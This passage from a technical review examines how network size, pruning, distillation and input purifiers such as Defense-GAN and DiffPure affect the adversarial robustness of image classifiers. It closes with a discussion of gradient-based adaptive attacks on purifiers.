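*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared ResNet-50, a CNN, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on ImageNet. With ordinary training, the transformer scored 22.1% and the CNN 17.8% under attack at a tiny ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, but both scored zero at 4/255. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two were equally robust to attack once the CNN used the transformer's training recipe. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that transformers are not inherently more robust.

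Training differences still complicate newer comparisons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four adversarially trained networks, two of them transformers. The older CNN among them, ResNet-101, was trained on a shorter schedule and with a different optimiser than the other three, so a difference in accuracy between it and the others could come from its design or its training.

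Design can affect accuracy even among CNNs with the same number of parameters. *RobArch* (2023) reports results for variants of ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet, all with about 25 million parameters. The variants differed in the number of channels in each part of the network and in how the layers were grouped. Accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 ranged from 25.3% to 32.1%. Clean accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 57.3%, and the network that was best on clean images was also best under attack.

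Removing parameters can make a network more robust. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) narrowed different parts of a WRN-34-10 and trained each version adversarially on CIFAR-10. Narrowing the last group of layers could improve robustness, while narrowing either of the earlier groups generally reduced it. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness because of where those parameters are.

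### An experiment to separate size from architecture

Unlike the units in an FCN, each convolutional unit in a CNN takes input from only a small patch of the image and shares its weights with the units at other positions. An experiment could separate these two differences by using a locally connected network, which has small patches but doesn't share weights. Such a network could threshold all 784 pixels of a digit with 7,840 parameters, using a separate 3-by-3 filter at each pixel, but it would have to learn each threshold separately.

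*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) compared fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks under ordinary training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. Accuracy differed much more between fully and locally connected networks than between locally connected and convolutional ones, so small patches mattered more than shared weights. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the values at different positions are uncorrelated. In this case, a locally connected network learns exactly what a convolutional one does but needs P times as many training steps, where P is the number of positions. Correlations between positions, which are common in images, can reduce the convolutional network's advantage.

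The same comparison under PGD training would settle most of the question about the 2021 FCN. It would train FCNs, locally connected networks and CNNs on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, at several matched sizes from about 90,000 to 3 million parameters, with settings tuned for each kind. If the number of parameters matters most, the three kinds should do about equally well at equal sizes. Two more versions of the 2021 FCN would test the other explanations. One would remove dropout and train for longer. The other would put a fixed pixel threshold in front of the FCN, which adds no trained parameters, so any large gain in robustness couldn't be due to size.

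Published work covers only parts of this design. Mirman and colleagues nearly matched network sizes but used certified training. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks* used PGD training, but its main tests included only one FCN, and it used a smaller perturbation budget on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues added fixed thresholds only to CNNs. *Concave Certificates* (2026) varied the width and depth of adversarially trained MNIST networks, but all had convolutional layers, and it reported only the gap between training and test accuracy.

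Some of the networks already exist. For example, the benchmarks in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on proving properties of networks, include a fully connected MNIST network with six layers of 500 units, trained with PGD at 0.3. The benchmark list does not include its robust accuracy.

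## Making small networks robust without a purifier

If adversarial training needs a large parameter set, the reason could be that small networks can't represent a robust classifier or that ordinary adversarial training fails to find one. If another method produces a robust network with the same layers, then a small network can represent one, and the obstacle was the training. If the other method also fails, that is much weaker evidence that small networks can't represent a robust classifier, because a better method might still succeed.

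### Pruning a large robust network

Pruning removes weights from a network by setting them to zero. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, start with a large network and prune it while training it on PGD attacks. Their method keeps a pruned copy, z, of the weights θ, and repeats three steps:

- Adjust θ to lower the loss on attacked images plus a penalty, (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖², which pulls θ towards the pruned copy.
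- Set z equal to θ + u, but keep only the filters with the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
- Add the remaining difference, θ − z, to u, which strengthens the pull wherever the two still disagree.

The large network therefore adapts gradually to losing its filters. Because pruning removes whole filters, the resulting network has the same layout as a small network and is easy to compare with one trained from scratch. The smallest MNIST network has about 13,500 parameters and the same layers as the smallest network of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 networks are versions of ResNet-18 and, by a hand count, range from about 44,000 parameters at width 1 to 11.2 million at width 16. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD accuracy, in per cent. The pruned columns show the most robust result for each final width.

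| Width | MNIST, from scratch | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.36 / 43.17 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.77 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 16 | 99.02 / 94.65 | – | 82.71 / 49.31 | – |

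On MNIST, the obstacle to making small networks robust was clearly training. When trained from scratch, the two smallest networks gave every digit the same label and scored 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set. Pruning produced a network as small as the smallest of these that had 92% accuracy under attack. The FCN in the 2021 experiment had 17 times as many parameters and scored 57% at the same attack budget.

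Ye and colleagues also tried to train the smallest network directly, using seven ways of choosing the random starting weights, several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two runs avoided the collapse, and both were much less accurate than the pruned network. Copying the large network's starting weights did not help either.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, pruning improved every size but gained the width-1 network only 3.6 of the 14.9 points that separate the smallest network from the largest. The width-1 network finished with nearly the same PGD accuracy, between 37.8% and 38.0%, whether Ye and colleagues began at width 2, 4, 8 or 16. One would expect this plateau if the network had reached the limit of what it can represent, but it could also be a limit of the pruning method.

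### Removing individual weights

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes individual weights instead of whole filters. It gives each weight a score and keeps the top-scoring weights, rather than the largest ones as is usual. It runs the network with only those weights and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss on attacked images. It then retrains the remaining weights.

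The method was tested on VGG-16, a CNN with 15.3 million parameters. After it removed 99% of the weights, leaving about 153,000, the network correctly classified 73.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 41.7% of those attacked with PGD. Keeping the largest weights instead gave 63.2% and 34.1%, and training an equally sparse network from scratch gave 34.4% and 24.6%.

That last comparison makes pruning look better than it is, because a VGG-16 with 99% of its connections removed is a poor design for a small network. The width-2 ResNet in the table above has about 175,000 parameters and reached 71.16% and 42.45% when trained from scratch, without the 500,000 extra training images that Sehwag and colleagues used. They tested against a stronger attack, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a sensible layout seems to have helped about as much as pruning did.

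Sehwag and colleagues' result for a WRN-28-4 is harder to match with a conventional small network. After HYDRA removed 99% of its 6.11 million parameters, leaving about 61,000, the network scored 75.6% on clean images and 47.3% under PGD. The extra images probably helped. The pruned network also keeps far more units than an ordinary network with 61,000 weights, so its parameter count understates its capacity. When they removed half of VGG-16's filters instead, PGD accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0%.

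One of their experiments separates representation from training especially well. They searched for a robust network inside an ordinarily trained VGG-16 that had 0% accuracy under PGD. Deleting half the weights and leaving the rest unchanged raised PGD accuracy to 43.5%.

Pruning reduces robustness more on harder images. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD fell from 32.0% to 21.4% with 95% of its weights removed and to 13.0% with 99% removed. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes work in which compression preserved robustness only if the method took robustness into account.

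### Copying a robust teacher

In distillation, a small network (the student) trains to reproduce the output probabilities of another network (the teacher). Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined this with adversarial training. Their method, ARD, minimises

α · t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) · L(S(x), y)

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The temperature t divides the class scores before they become probabilities, which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and the factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients this causes. PGD finds the perturbation δ that most raises the student's ordinary loss. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the second term, so the student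 learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the correct labels altogether. Their method, RSLAD, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

and chooses δ to maximise the second divergence. As they point out, TRADES already does something similar, with the network acting as its own teacher.

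Both methods were tested on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10 teacher that had about 46 million parameters, 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training method | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters | MobileNetV2, 2.3 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.38 / 45.83 | 82.48 / 46.32 |
| TRADES | 81.93 / 49.23 | 80.57 / 47.17 |
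| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19 | 83.20 / 48.34 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49 | 83.40 / 50.17 |

RSLAD beat PGD training by 5.7 points on ResNet-18 and 3.9 on MobileNetV2. TRADES is a fairer baseline because the teacher was also trained with TRADES. RSLAD closed 59% of the gap between TRADES and the teacher for ResNet-18, and 51% for MobileNetV2.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. When Goldblum and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, PGD accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Their baseline was weak, since Zi and colleagues got 49.11% from PGD training on the same architecture, so the real gain may be closer to two points. Still, the network's size didn't change, so the gain has to come from better training. With the same ResNet-18 teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 50.22%, almost the same as the 50.42% it reached with the WRN-34-10 teacher.

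### Teachers that are too confident

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students with four teachers from RobustBench:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 |
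| WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 |

Zi and colleagues suggested that a student stops benefiting when its teacher is too much larger than it is. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the worst teacher here was the smallest. The two bad teachers were very confident, even on images that fooled the student, and their students showed robust overfitting.

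The same two researchers then looked for the cause. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained each of four architectures 60 times on CIFAR-10, using six versions of adversarial training and distillation with ten random seeds each. They counted the training images that all 60 networks got wrong at the point of peak robustness:

| Network | Images that every run got wrong | Share of the 50,000 training images |
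|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

This is the best evidence that small networks are limited in what they can represent. The choice of training method also mattered little for the smallest network, MobileNetV2. Across the six methods, the number of images that all ten seeds got wrong ranged from 11,926 to 13,898 for MobileNetV2 and from 2,579 to 9,682 for WRN-34-10. However, all six methods train on attacked images in much the same way, and pruning was not among them. Lee and Chung call the images that every seed got wrong "unlearnable", but their experiment can't establish that.

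Their explanation for the bad teachers starts from a student that can't detect the feature identifying some image's class. Suppose there are two classes, the student's score for the correct one is z, and the teacher gives the correct class probability p. The student's loss is

p · ln(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^z)

If the teacher is unsure and p is ½, the loss is lowest at z = 0, so the student can't reduce it by changing its output. If p is close to 1, the loss keeps falling until z is large. The student can't raise z by using the feature, so it memorises the noise in that image, which doesn't help on new images and makes the network easier to attack. The proof assumes that the student can't represent the feature, so it shows the consequences of that limit but not whether real networks have it.

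### Limiting the attack during training

*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) makes a small change to PGD training that needs no second network. The attack on each training image stops just before the probability of the correct label falls below a threshold, c. If that probability is already below c on the clean image, training uses the clean image.

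This keeps the attack from raising the loss on any image above ln(1/c). With ten classes and c = 0.1, the limit is ln 10, which is the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability. With this cap, ignoring the image therefore does much less to reduce the training loss.

The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters, taken from a PyTorch tutorial. Standard PGD training collapsed at all three learning rates tested. The accuracies below are for the first 1,000 test images, under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts.

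| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | collapsed | collapsed |
| Sensible training, c = 0.1 | 57.9 | 25.9 |
| Sensible training, c = 0.5 | 64.1 | 6.9 |
| Sensible training, c = 0.7 | 67.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 0.0 |

Kim and Wang recommend a c of at least 0.5, but here only the lower value gave useful robustness. Ye and colleagues also saw a network with the same layers collapse. By pruning a wider network, they reached 53.3% clean and 32.4% PGD accuracy, though probably under a weaker attack. Two unrelated methods therefore made this network partly robust, so its size did not cause the collapse.

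The cap can reduce robustness once a network is large enough for standard training to work. On a CIFAR-10 network with wider fully connected layers, standard training scored 31.5% under PGD. Sensible training with c = 0.1 scored 27.6%, although its clean accuracy was 12 points higher.

On MNIST, an even smaller change kept the 13,500-parameter network from collapsing. The change was to set c = 0, so that the method attacks only the digits that the network already classifies correctly. Standard PGD training failed on the same network with otherwise identical settings.

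Kim and Wang also give an example where the classifier really is too simple. One class has clusters of points at (1, 7) and (1, −7), the other has a single cluster at (−1, 0), and the attacker can move a point by 1.6. A curved boundary is robust for nearly every point. A straight line can either separate the clean points, leaving almost all of them open to attack, or misclassify one cluster to protect the others. Standard adversarial training kept switching between these two lines. Sensible training converged to the line that separates the clean points, so it kept accuracy but gained little robustness.

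Gradually increasing the perturbation budget, as Mirman and colleagues generally did, may also make early training easier. Sehwag and colleagues increased it over 60 passes through the training data when they used certified training on a CNN with 210,000 parameters. The network reached a guaranteed robust accuracy of 42.0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. They didn't train the same network without the gradual increase, so it is unclear how much the increase contributed.

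### More images for small networks

Training on generated images has so far helped small networks more than distillation has. Lee and Chung list a ResNet-18 trained on generated images, with 11.17 million parameters, 84.59% clean accuracy and 55.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. A PreActResNet-18, which reorders the operations in each ResNet block, has 12.55 million parameters and reaches 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 7 points above that of the RSLAD student of Zi and colleagues, and 6 points above that of the best student in the 2025 experiments.

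Small networks seem to gain less than large ones from a better training recipe. Sehwag and colleagues pruned VGG-16 under two recipes, plain PGD training and a newer one that included 500,000 extra images. The newer recipe raised the full network's PGD accuracy by 7.7 points, from 44.2% to 51.9%. With 99% of the weights removed, the gain was 3.8 points, from 37.9% to 41.7%. The newer recipe also used a different loss, so the extra images may not account for all of either gain.

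### The remaining gap

These are some of the best AutoAttack results for small networks on CIFAR-10, with the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues for comparison:

| Network | Parameters, in millions | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 95% pruned | 0.77 | HYDRA, extra images | 78.9 | 44.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | RSLAD | 83.40 | 50.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 |
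| PreActResNet-18 | 12.55 | Generated images | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | Generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The PreActResNet-18 trails the largest network by 15.2 points. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, the difference in the number of parameters accounts for only about 5.5 of those points, and the rest would come from the amount and quality of the training images and other training details. The 5.5-point estimate is probably too low, because small networks trained on a lot of data did worse than the formula predicts.

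These methods close more of the gap on some datasets, and between some pairs of networks, than on others. On MNIST, pruning recovered 97% of the difference in PGD accuracy between Ye and colleagues' smallest and largest networks. On CIFAR-10, pruning recovered about a quarter of that difference, and RSLAD recovered 50% to 60% of the gap in AutoAttack accuracy between the student network and its teacher.

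Most of these methods need a large network during training. Pruning starts from one, distillation usually copies one, and training on generated images requires an image generator. Sensible training and distillation between networks of the same size are the exceptions. Once the large network exists, the extra training time can be small. With a trained teacher, ARD took 41.06 hours on one graphics processor, while adversarial training of the same MobileNetV2 took 41.09 hours. After training, the developer can discard the teacher or generator and classify images with only the small network.

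## How purifiers work and how large they are

A purifier processes every image before classification, so it is still needed after training, unlike a teacher network. The purifier's parameters therefore count towards the size of the finished defence, although results tables for purification often list only the classifier.

### Defense-GAN: the nearest generated image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images look real. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) train a GAN on clean images and keep its generator, G, as a purifier. They expect G to reproduce a clean digit closely, but not the perturbation added to it.

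For each input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the generated image G(z) to the classifier, which never receives x itself. The search begins at R random values of z and takes L gradient steps from each.

Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of search steps and the number of starting points on MNIST, using FGSM attacks created on a substitute network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. With ten starting points, accuracy rose from 79.6% after 25 steps to 93.3% after 400, then fell to 90.8% after 1,600. A long search begins to reproduce the perturbation as well as the digit. The number of starting points mattered more. At 100 steps each, accuracy rose from 53.3% with one starting point to 94.6% with twenty.

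### PixelDefend: a more probable image nearby

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that works out how probable an image is. The PixelCNN goes through the image row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In *PixelDefend*'s tests, the PixelCNN typically assigned attacked images a much lower probability than clean ones, even though it had trained only on clean images. The purifier therefore searches for the most probable image within an ℓ∞ distance ε_defend of the input. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend sets one pixel value at a time. It computes the probability of each of the 256 possible levels and picks the most probable one within ε_defend of the original level. PixelDefend thus edits the input, whereas Defense-GAN generates a new image.

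If ε_defend is too small, much of the attack remains, and if it is too large, every input turns into the same highly probable image. On CIFAR-10, the researchers let PixelDefend change each pixel value by up to 16 of the 255 levels, twice the usual attack budget. This raised a ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest of several attacks that ignored the purifier, at 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. An attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that took the purifier into account reduced the 46% to 9%.

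### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, starts partway through this process. It first adds noise to the attacked image, xₐ, up to a time t* between 0 and 1:

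x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n

Here n is random Gaussian noise, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), where β sets how fast the noise builds up. As t* grows, α(t*) falls from 1 towards 0, so the result contains less of the image and more noise.

DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001, which takes about 100 steps when t* = 0.1. At each step, the same network estimates how to change the image to make it more probable, given how much noise should remain. DiffPure makes a small change in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, it passes the cleaned image to the classifier.

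In the usual schedule for this kind of model, β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1, the formula multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.063, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. At t = 1, the formula multiplies the image by less than 0.01, so almost nothing is left of it.

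Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the object. Nie and colleagues have a theorem for each side of this trade-off. They prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as t increases, which favours a large t*. They also prove that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

‖a‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

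where a is the attacker's perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t*, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. The last two terms grow with t*, which favours a small value. But this bound is lowest at t* = 0, where DiffPure would return the attacked image unchanged, so the theorems can't pick the best t*.

Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. As t* increased on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose and then fell. They chose t* = 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks at 0.5. On ImageNet, they used 0.15 for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. *ADBM* (2024) reports that more noise also lowered clean accuracy under a PGD attack that used the full gradient of the purifier, but robust accuracy kept rising.

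DiffPure's robustness also depends on how it uses its network. When Nie and colleagues ran the same diffusion model backwards without adding fresh noise at each step, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version. Part of the difference may come from the attack, since randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to find an effective perturbation.

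### Purifier sizes

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact parameter counts. It presents a purifier for mobile systems such as self-driving cars, drones and robots, and compares it with DiffPure, run with a diffusion model of about 35.7 million parameters.

The size of Defense-GAN's generator can be estimated from its list of layers. If the first layer's 4,096 outputs form 256 maps of 4 by 4 values, the convolutional layers have about 2.46 million parameters. The first layer adds 4,096 weights for each number in the input z, plus biases. With a z of 100 numbers, a common choice, the total would be about 2.9 million.

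| Purifier and dataset | Purifier's parameters | Classifier | Classifier's parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | about 2.9 million | FCN with two layers of 200 units | 199,210 | 14 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 35,746,307 | ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 42 |
| LightPure, CIFAR-10 | 45,610,598 | ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 53 |
| LightPure, traffic signs | 45,610,598 | ResNet-20 | 272,474 | 167 |
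| SOAP with label consistency, CIFAR-10 | none added | Small ResNet | about 172,000 | 0 |

PixelDefend is missing because its paper doesn't give the size of the PixelCNN. The ResNet it protected on CIFAR-10 had about 0.95 million parameters, counted by hand.

Nie and colleagues name the pretrained diffusion models they used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but do not give their sizes. The CIFAR-10 model has "deep" in its name, so it may be larger than the one Khalili and colleagues ran. The ImageNet model handles images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, and is unlikely to be smaller.

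A purifier's relative size depends on the classifier it is paired with. A diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters is about as large as a WRN-28-10, so adding it to that classifier roughly doubles the total parameter count. The same diffusion model is about 200 times the size of the small CIFAR-10 network from the 2021 experiment.

When LightPure protects a ResNet-56 classifier, the classifier takes up 3.3 MB of memory and the purifier 174 MB. Khalili and colleagues compare this with a defence that stores at least ten versions of the classifier and takes a vote. Ten versions of ResNet-56 need about 35 MB, a fifth of what the purifier needs. The purifier and classifier together have about 46.5 million parameters, less than 2% of them in the classifier. That total is close to the size of the adversarially trained WRN-34-10 that Zi and colleagues used as a teacher, so a developer with room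 for this purifier has room for a much larger classifier instead.

SOAP is an exception because it gets its guidance from the classifier's own encoder. With label consistency, it adds no parameters to the classifier. On MNIST it also needs a decoder, whose size Shi and colleagues do not report. Their FCN has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and about 235,000 parameters, slightly more than the Defense-GAN FCN in the table. A decoder with the same layers in reverse order would also have about 235,000, bringing the total to about 470,000, which is more than the CNN in the 2021 paper's appendix has. So even SOAP's lead on the "small" MNIST network may have come from a defence larger than the CNN.

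### Faster purifiers and smaller ones

Most work on making purifiers practical reduces the number of steps rather than the number of parameters. LightPure adds noise to the input once and removes it with a single pass through a generator. This makes it about ten times as fast as DiffPure, but its generator has 28% more parameters than the diffusion model in the comparison.

Purifying an input in a single pass is harder to learn than doing it in many small ones. When Khalili and colleagues trained the generator with one round of added noise, it mostly learned to copy its input. They fixed this by adding noise twice during training and giving the generator the noisier version. Without the second round, robustness fell by more than half. The final version averaged more than 80% robust accuracy across datasets under "grey-box" attacks, in which the attacker has only partial access to the defence.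 Khalili and colleagues suggest pruning or distilling the generator in future work.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, shorten the process by distillation. Their purifier compresses the image into a smaller representation, adds noise, then applies a consistency model, a network trained to jump from any point in the denoising process straight to its end. A decoder turns the result back into an image. Purification takes about 0.2 seconds per image. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, but this does not make the purifier small, because the full network still has to run on every input.

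*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) presents MAEP, a purifier that does not use diffusion. MAEP is an autoencoder that learns to turn attacked images into clean ones. During training, it receives only half of each image and also has to fill in the missing patches. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, MAEP scored 88.7% and DiffPure 87.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but in both cases the attack did not take the purifier into account.

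Other purifiers need little or nothing besides the classifier. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, describe an earlier design that adds a network of only two layers. Their own purifier, ZeroPur, has no trained parts at all. It works in two stages:

- It blurs the image and compares the classifier's internal features for the blurred and unblurred versions. It then changes the unblurred image in small steps so that its features move towards those of the blurred one, and repeats this several times.
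- Blurring gives a useful direction but destroys detail, so ZeroPur goes back to the input and pushes its features along the direction found in the first stage. A penalty keeps the image from changing too much.

ZeroPur guides purification using the classifier's features and a fixed assumption that blurring moves an attacked image closer to a natural one. Like SOAP, it depends on the quality of those features, and a very small classifier may not have learned good ones.

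There is very little direct evidence on how large a purifier needs to be. One small experiment used a purifier for images that an attacker has partly covered. This purifier models the covering with an auxiliary network. On traffic signs with a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, robust accuracy was 74.2% when the auxiliary network was a three-layer CNN and 71.3% when it was a small ResNet. Clean accuracy was about 93% with either. The simpler network was therefore good enough to model the covering, but this is only one part of the purification, so the result is only weak evidence about shrinking a whole purifier.

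A more useful experiment would train the same diffusion purifier at several widths, place each version in front of the same small classifier, and run an adaptive attack on each combination. If robust accuracy stayed high as the purifier shrank, purification would have an advantage for small defences.

### Where the capacity goes

Shi and colleagues write that purification, unlike adversarial training, does not need a large parameter set. For purifiers such as Defense-GAN, this is a reasonable claim about the classifier, because if the purifier works, the classifier only has to label images that look clean, which small networks can do well.

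Results from Samangouei and colleagues fit this. They tested four MNIST classifiers with FGSM attacks made on a substitute network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of attacked digits classified correctly.

| Classifier | No defence | Defense-GAN | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a CNN | 63.4 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| B, a CNN | 28.2 | 90.6 | 20.9 |
| C, a CNN | 66.5 | 93.6 | 98.3 |
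| D, an FCN | 46.4 | 92.7 | 76.7 |

The choice of classifier made a difference of only three points with Defense-GAN, but 77 points with adversarial training. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because classifier B did worst even though it has over 700,000 parameters by a hand count, more than three times as many as the FCN. The adversarial training used only FGSM, and the attack had no access to either defence.

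Among large classifiers, size has little effect on either defence. In Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack tests with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, replacing WRN-28-10 with the much larger WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points for DiffPure and by 2.5 points for the best networks adversarially trained without extra data.

A purifier needs capacity even when the classifier is small. Samangouei and colleagues argue that clean images should pass through Defense-GAN almost unchanged, but the result they rely on assumes that the GAN has enough capacity to represent the data. A generator that can't produce some kinds of digit will replace them with something else, and the classifier can't recover the information lost.

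Including the generator changes the 2021 comparison. If Shi and colleagues used the same generator as the original paper, Defense-GAN and their FCN together had about 3.1 million parameters, about as many as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. That network reached 93.2% accuracy under PGD with adversarial training alone, while Defense-GAN with the FCN reached 84.1% under a PGD attack that ignored the purifier.

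MAEP's results suggest that a purifier may not always need to model clean images in detail. Chen and Lu trained MAEP on CIFAR-10 and used it on ImageNet, in front of a ResNet-50. Robust accuracy under purifier-blind AutoAttack at 4/255 was 70.6%, only 3.3 points lower than when they trained it on ImageNet. MAEP had apparently learned what perturbations look like, and this knowledge transfers between datasets better than knowledge of particular objects. It may be easier to fit into a small network, but an attacker who knows the purifier can choose perturbations unlike those it was trained on.

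If a device runs several classifiers on similar images, they can share one separate purifier, which reduces the total size. A purifier can also protect a classifier that the developer has no right or ability to retrain, which Khalili and colleagues describe as an advantage of purification in general. For a single small classifier that the developer can retrain, the purifier is usually the larger part of the defence.

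## How purification holds up when the attacker targets the purifier

Designers have often tested their purifiers with attacks computed without the purifier, or with adaptive attacks that had poor gradients. Other researchers then attacked the same purifiers with better gradients and found lower robust accuracy, in some cases close to zero.

### Getting a gradient through a purifier

To attack f(π(x)), an attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the input x. By the chain rule, this is the classifier's gradient at the purified image multiplied by the derivative of the purifier π. The classifier's gradient is easy to compute, but the purifier's derivative often isn't.

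Attackers can have difficulty computing gradients through a purifier that takes many steps. DiffPure, for example, runs its diffusion model about 100 times per image. Ordinary differentiation stores the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Gradients can also shrink to almost zero or become extremely large over so many steps.

Another is that some operations have no useful derivative. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced. BPDA runs the real purifier forwards but uses the derivative of a simpler function on the way back. The usual choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so that

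∇ₓ L(f(π(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = π(x)

This works best if the purifier barely changes the image, but diffusion purifiers change it a lot. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64.

Randomness is a third obstacle. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so a perturbation that beats one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over K runs with different random draws ω₁, …, ω_K:

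(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(π(x; ωₖ)), y)

The attacker then follows the direction that raises the loss on average. Each attack step takes K times as much computation.

An attack can also miss part of the gradient by accident. Some purifiers compute a gradient of their own at each step, and by default the software library PyTorch treats this inner gradient as a constant when it differentiates the whole defence. The attack then runs without an error message but ignores part of the purifier. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) corrected this in tests of two versions of a purifier called CLIPure, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0% for both. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found a similar fault in the tests of MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78%,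 even though the defence was allowed a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image.

### Nine defences measured again
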